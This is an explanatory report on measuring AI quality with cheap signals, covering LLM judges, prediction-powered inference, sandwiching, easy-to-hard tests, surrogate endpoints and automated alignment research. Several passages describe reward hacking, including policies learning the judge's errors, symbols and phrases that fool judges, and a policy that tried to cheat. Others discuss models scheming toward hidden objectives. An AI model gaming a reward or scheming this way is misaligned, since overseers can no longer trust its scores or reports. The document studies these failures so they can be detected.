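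The method gives a valid interval even if the judge is inaccurate or its errors aren't random, but a poor judge makes the interval wider. In the original version, the interval can be wider than one computed from the gold labels alone, but *PPI++* (2023) adds a weight that reduces the judge's influence when its scores are uninformative. In the example, the best weight is about 0.75, which narrows the interval to ±4.7 points.

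The labelled and unlabelled answers must still be random samples from the same source, at least in the basic version of the method, and the judge must not have learned from the labelled sample. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that using the same data to build the judge and to measure its errors makes those errors look too small and the interval too narrow. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many gold labels to collect, and notes that people who treat predictions as gold labels collect too few.

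*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) similarly builds the judge's true and false positive rates into the estimate. These rates can differ between evaluated models, as they did in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, so a correction measured on one model could be badly wrong for a stronger one.

### The limit for judges of stronger models

How many gold labels a judge can save depends on its correlation with the gold labels, ρ. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that for yes-or-no scores and random samples, no unbiased method can make n gold labels worth more than

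n / (1 − ρ²)

however many cheap labels there are. They also show that ρ² is at most 0.5 if the judge agrees with the gold labels no more often than the evaluated model is right. In that case, a judge can at most double the value of each gold label, which saves half of them.

Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly and a judge's verdicts are also 90% accurate. At best, the judge rejects all the wrong answers, which are 10% of the total, and also rejects correct answers that make up another 10%. Half of its rejections are then mistakes, the squared correlation between its verdicts and the gold labels (ρ²) is 0.44, and each gold label is as useful as 1.8 would be without the judge. A judge that accepts every answer is also 90% accurate, but its verdicts carry no information and don't reduce the number of gold labels needed.

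High agreement does not ensure a correct ranking of models either. Suppose a judge gets 80% of yes-or-no questions right and marks other models by its own answers. Models A and B are right wherever the judge is. A also gets a quarter of the remaining questions right, and B gets half, so their true scores are 85% and 90%. But the judge marks their correct answers wrong on the questions it gets wrong itself, so it gives A 95% and B 90%. Dorner and colleagues calculate that, without further assumptions, agreement would have to exceed 99% to rank models that differ by less than two points.

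In the paper's experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and MT-Bench, a set of conversations, judges' verdicts never doubled the value of gold labels except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts helped somewhat, but still did not double the value when the evaluated model was stronger than the judge.

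The limit is looser when judging is easier than answering. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, a gold label can be worth up to four without the judge. Programs that check proofs or run code could therefore save far more gold labels than a language model judge that has to solve the problem itself.

Prediction-powered inference corrects the average but not the individual labels. A policy trained on the judge's verdicts would still learn from the 22 answers the judge wrongly accepted. The correction also removes only errors that the gold labels reveal. If the experts and the judge accept the same wrong answer, the difference between their verdicts is zero, and the error stays in the estimate.

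## Tests to run before relying on a cheap signal

A developer with a few hundred gold labels has to choose which cases to use them on. Labels on ordinary cases show only how well the signal correlates with the target. To find out whether the signal still points towards the target in cases the supervisor cannot check, researchers need experiments where someone else can check those cases.

### Sandwiching

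Cotra proposed one such design, sandwiching, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). It uses a task at which a model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than a group of experts. The non-experts have to get the model to perform as well as it would under the experts' supervision. In one of Cotra's examples, people fluent in English and French first train a model to translate, which sets the standard. People who barely know one of the languages then try to reach that standard by some other process.

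The experts give no help until the end, when they grade the result. Until then, the non-experts have no sure way to tell whether the model is right, just as no one would with a superhuman system. But here the researchers can find out afterwards from the experts' grades.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Participants answered 100 multiple-choice questions with help from a chat model that often made mistakes. One group answered exam questions from MMLU, and the other had five minutes per question to answer questions about stories of about 5,000 words from the QuALITY dataset.

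| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts, or readers without a time limit (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

With the model's help, people closed about 40% of the gap between the best model result and the experts on MMLU, and 37% on QuALITY. They did this partly by asking the model about each option separately, restarting the conversation to see if the answer changed, and requesting quotations they could look up.

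However, they could not reliably tell when they had succeeded. On 84 MMLU questions, the participants' combined vote had a confidence of 99%, so about one answer should have been wrong. Only the answer key revealed that about 16 were wrong.

The experiment was also easier than real oversight. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, which showed them which strategies worked. Bowman and colleagues excluded one person from each group of five who did better alone than the model did and so wasn't a weak supervisor. They didn't train a model on the participants' answers, so the experiment tested only whether assisted participants' answers correlate with the target. In Cotra's full version, non-experts train the model and experts then grade it, which also tests what the model learned.

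If researchers revise their method each time the experts grade a sandwiching experiment, some of the experts' knowledge gets into the method, which can undermine the experiment. The final attempt should therefore use a task the experts have not yet graded.

*Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) extends sandwiching from questions with a correct answer to requests where success depends on what the user wants. A user without expertise in software development tries to get a strong model to write a document that matches an intention the user cannot fully specify. An expert who took no part in the work then assesses the match. The expert can grade the document only if the user's intention is known.

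No version of sandwiching can show that a method works when the model knows more than every expert. The non-experts might succeed only because the model still makes the kind of mistakes people can catch by asking for quotations or checking for consistency.

### From easy cases to hard ones

In an easy-to-hard test, researchers train a model on cases that people can label and test it on harder ones. They have labels for the harder cases too, but use them only for grading. This tests whether the relation between signal and target holds on new cases, which is part of the strongest version of the assumption. It does not test what happens under optimisation pressure.

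Early results were mostly encouraging, except those on chess puzzles in 2023. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase et al., 2024) found that language models trained on easy questions often did nearly as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun et al., 2024) used reward models trained on the easier levels of a mathematics benchmark to assess solutions to the harder levels. The ability to evaluate solutions carried over better than the ability to write them.

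*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports less encouraging results. It divided the questions in six benchmarks into ten bands of difficulty, and found that generalisation got worse as the gap between the training and test bands grew. This also happened when models were trained on hard questions and tested on easy ones, so the mismatch seems to matter, not only the difficulty.

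The two sets of results may differ partly because the studies measured difficulty differently. Hase and colleagues mostly used human measures, such as the school grade a question was written for, while the 2025 study estimated difficulty from models' performance. Questions that are hard for people need not be hard for a model. The human measure is the relevant one for oversight, because labels are unavailable for questions that people can't judge.

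The training method matters too. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained models on small planning problems and tested them on larger ones, measuring size by the graph that describes each problem. Every method except plain supervised fine-tuning improved performance on the larger problems. Transferring a procedure to a different representation of the problem was harder than transferring it to a larger problem. A developer who tests only for difficulty could therefore miss failures caused by a change in representation.

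In *MetaLint* (2025), transfer from easy rules to harder ones depended on the training instructions. The task was to find code that breaks a rule of good practice. Models were trained on rules that an automatic tool can check, then tested on harder rules with examples that people had selected by hand. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model improved on the harder rules when each training example came with a description of the rule. It scored zero when the same 50,000 examples came with only a general request to find problems. The scoring was strict about naming the right kind of problem, which probably contributed to the zero. Still, the labels were the same in both cases, so an easy-to-hard result applies only to the combination of labels and instructions that produced it.

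Even the hardest cases in such a test have labels. Cases that nobody can label are harder still, and a developer has to guess whether the trend in performance will continue for them. Testing at several levels of difficulty at least shows the trend, which a single comparison of easy and hard cases does not.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Medical researchers have a formal standard for substitutes of this kind. A surrogate endpoint is a measurement, such as blood pressure, that a clinical trial uses in place of an outcome that matters to patients, such as survival. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed in 1989 that a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. The surrogate has to predict the outcome, and it also has to satisfy

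P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

Treated and untreated patients with the same surrogate value must have the same prospects. The treatment's whole effect on the outcome then passes through the surrogate.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) shows why it isn't enough for a signal to predict the outcome. Among people who had survived a heart attack, those with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. CAST compared two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, with a placebo. It enrolled only patients whose irregular beats the drugs had already suppressed in a preliminary phase. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo. Irregular beats did predict death in untreated patients, but the drugs also did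 harm that didn't show up in a count of irregular beats, so they would have looked successful in a trial that measured only heartbeats.

Training a policy is an intervention in the same sense. Training is the treatment, the score is the surrogate and quality is the outcome. Prentice's criterion requires that responses with the same score be equally good before and after training. Checking this requires gold labels on the trained policy's responses.

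The criterion is too strict for rewards. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, with random errors. If training raises the share of correct answers from 50% to 80%, the share of accepted answers that are correct rises from 82% to 95%. The criterion fails because that share changed, even though training improved the policy as intended. A more useful test is whether the judge's error rates on correct and wrong answers have stayed the same. If the judge starts accepting more of the wrong answers, the policy may be learning to produce the kinds of wrong answers that the judge accepts.

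### A test sequence for one project

Suppose a developer wants to train a model to summarise scientific papers, using an AI judge's verdicts as the reward. The target is faithfulness to the paper, and the gold label is the verdict of a specialist who has read the paper. The developer could run five tests and decide in advance which results would end the project.

| Test | What it probes | What it cannot show |
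|---|---|---|
| Specialists label a random sample of summaries | Correlation with the target | Whether the policy will learn the judge's errors |
| The developer sorts the judge's errors by type | Which errors the policy could absorb | Patterns that nobody thought to look for |
| A second policy trains on shuffled verdicts | Whether the gain comes from the judge's information | Whether the gain will last |
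| Specialists in another field label summaries from that field | New cases | Optimisation pressure |
| The policy trains briefly, and specialists label its new summaries | Optimisation pressure | What longer training would find |

**Gold labels.** The developer asks specialists to label 200 summaries written by the untrained model. Two specialists label some of the same summaries so the developer can measure how often they disagree. Gold labels contain errors too. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that collected a model's supposedly wrong answers to use as bad labels, and found that 16.4% of them were correct. Suppose the specialists find 100 summaries faithful and 100 unfaithful, and the judge accepts 90 of the faithful summaries and 20 of the unfaithful ones.

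**Types of error.** Rerunning the judge on the same summaries shows which wrong verdicts change between runs. Those that persist may follow a pattern. Suppose the judge accepts 12 of the 25 unfaithful summaries that quote precise figures, but only 8 of the 75 that don't. Its false-positive rate is then 48% with figures and 11% without. To check whether the figures are responsible, the developer can add some to unfaithful summaries that the judge rejected and see whether the verdict changes. A policy can easily learn to quote figures, so it could probably exploit this error.

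The developer should also test the judge on responses that no sensible model would write at first. According to Gupta and Joshi, single symbols and generic opening phrases led Llama-3-70B, acting as a judge, to accept wrong answers 80.6% of the time on average, and larger judges were not reliably safer. When researchers searched for these triggers among the judge's own likely outputs, they raised false-positive rates above 90% for 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. That result is an upper bound, and more realistic triggers worked less often.

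For the random-reward control, the developer shuffles the judge's verdicts among the summaries of each paper and trains a second policy on the shuffled verdicts.

A judge tested on biology papers may do worse on economics papers, just as reward models lost accuracy on other preference datasets. The policy can also do worse in the new field, so specialists in that field should label summaries before and after training.

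**A short training run.** The developer trains the policy on the judge's verdicts and has specialists label 200 new summaries at each of two checkpoints. The results might look like this.

| Updates | Judge accepts | Faithful, according to specialists | Unfaithful summaries the judge accepts | Accepted summaries that are faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55% | 50% | 20% | 82% |
| 200 | 66% | 60% | 30% | 82% |
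| 400 | 85.5% | 55% | 80% | 58% |

The judge's acceptance rate keeps rising, so the last checkpoint looks best by reward alone. The specialists' ratings fall by only 5 points between 200 and 400 updates, which could be due to chance in samples of 200. The false-positive rate's rise from 30% to 80% is a much clearer sign of a problem, though its earlier rise from 20% to 30% could also be due to chance.

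A short run can also end before a problem appears. In the studies Gupta and Joshi review, one policy's true reward began to diverge from its measured reward after about 250 training steps, and another's at around 450. In a third study, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly by settling on empty answers within about 170 steps. At that rate, a single run would miss the problem half the time, and three runs would all miss it one time in eight. An early clean result isn't conclusive either, since one policy tried to cheat, failed, stopped and later succeeded.

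Rephrasing provides an additional check, and it needs no gold labels. Another model rewrites the trained policy's summaries without changing their content, and the judge scores them again. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 43% of the reward gained in training disappeared after rephrasing. If the rewriting preserved the content, that part of the gain must have depended on wording.

Before training begins, the developer writes down a stopping rule, such as "stop if the judge accepts more than 40% of unfaithful summaries, and return to the last checkpoint that passed". With 80 to 100 unfaithful summaries per sample, the measured rate is accurate to within about 10 points, so a 25% threshold would cause false alarms and a 70% threshold would stop training too late. The developer sets the rule in advance because people who want a project to succeed can usually find a reason to discount a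 bad result.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner took a similar precaution in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, where AI agents developed training methods to reduce ten measurable problems, such as deception and sycophancy. Each agent had to describe its method in writing before it saw any results, and could not change the description afterwards. The researchers used one held-out benchmark to choose among the leading methods and a separate behavioural audit to test the chosen one. The summarisation project needs the same separation between selection and testing, because if a checkpoint is chosen for scoring highest on one set of gold labels, that score will probably overstate its quality.

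### Tasks that nobody can grade

All these tests need somebody who can recognise a right answer. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, consider tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Their main example is alignment research. Some developers plan to have AI agents do a growing share of it, including estimating the probability that the next generation of agents is scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden objective. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could be disastrously wrong even if the agents doing the research are not scheming.

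It is hard to predict how training on a weak signal will generalise. For example, developers might train an agent to forecast the results of existing honesty tests, because they can grade the forecasts, and hope that it also learns to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. But if the existing tests do not measure honesty well, the agent can forecast their results perfectly without learning what honesty looks like. Developers also cannot measure how well the skill carries over, because they cannot grade the experiments the agent designs. They would need either a theory that predicts generalisation without those grades or a better way to grade, such as debate, and neither is available yet for tasks of this kind.

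Training on human approval makes matters worse, because the errors that remain will tend to be ones reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers would not think to look for. For example, Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model under examination that it is being tested.

The other difficulty is combining evidence. Suppose a reviewer starts out thinking that scheming is as likely as not. Ten papers then each report a result that is three times as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming are 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, to 1. But suppose they all rely on one theory of how models behave, and this theory has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, the papers would look equally reassuring whether or not the model was scheming. Allowing for that possibility, the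 probability of scheming is about 9%, and no number of further papers based on the same theory can reduce it, even if each paper is correct on its own terms.

Reviewers can allow for a shared theory if they know about it, but they may not. Bowkis and colleagues point out that groups of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them are correlated. A calculation based on pairs, like the one that gave nine judges two effective votes, would miss this. Existing oversight methods don't solve this either. Debate breaks a claim into parts whose verdicts combine by simple logic, but a safety estimate has to combine many probabilities that depend on one another in unknown ways.

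In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose such mistakes. In alignment, the most direct experiment is to deploy the system and see what it does, which could be catastrophic. Griffin, in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, describes this as a trade-off in which more direct feedback is less safe to obtain.

Some researchers are more hopeful. In *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), Carlsmith argues that much alignment research resembles ordinary empirical science, which people are fairly good at evaluating. Many people will also try to develop ways to evaluate AI work, because other industries need them too. But Carlsmith acknowledges that these methods could arrive too late, and that some alignment research may be unusually hard to evaluate. Leike expects automated researchers to emerge through gradual improvements to existing models,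 which would let developers adjust their safeguards along the way. But he concedes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that tasks requiring research taste may become a bottleneck.

The best-supported reply is to automate only research whose results people can measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose their ten problems partly for this reason, citing the warning by Bowkis and colleagues. For all ten, the agents' top-scoring method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Optimising a single benchmark did not generalise, so the agents had to improve on three to five at once. This is good evidence that AI agents can do useful alignment research where success is measurable. However, some of the benchmarks rely on AI judges, whose errors the agents could exploit, and the approach deliberately leaves out the tasks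 that most concern Bowkis and colleagues.

For those tasks, Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments in which somebody knows the answer. Agents could try to reproduce the conclusions of research completed after their training data ended. Researchers could test whether agents combine evidence correctly by having them forecast sets of related events. One team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers, and another team could try to find them with AI assistance. A method that fails such a test is not ready for questions nobody can answer. Even if a method passes, a developer who uses it on those questions is still assuming that success on cases people can check carries over to cases they cannot.
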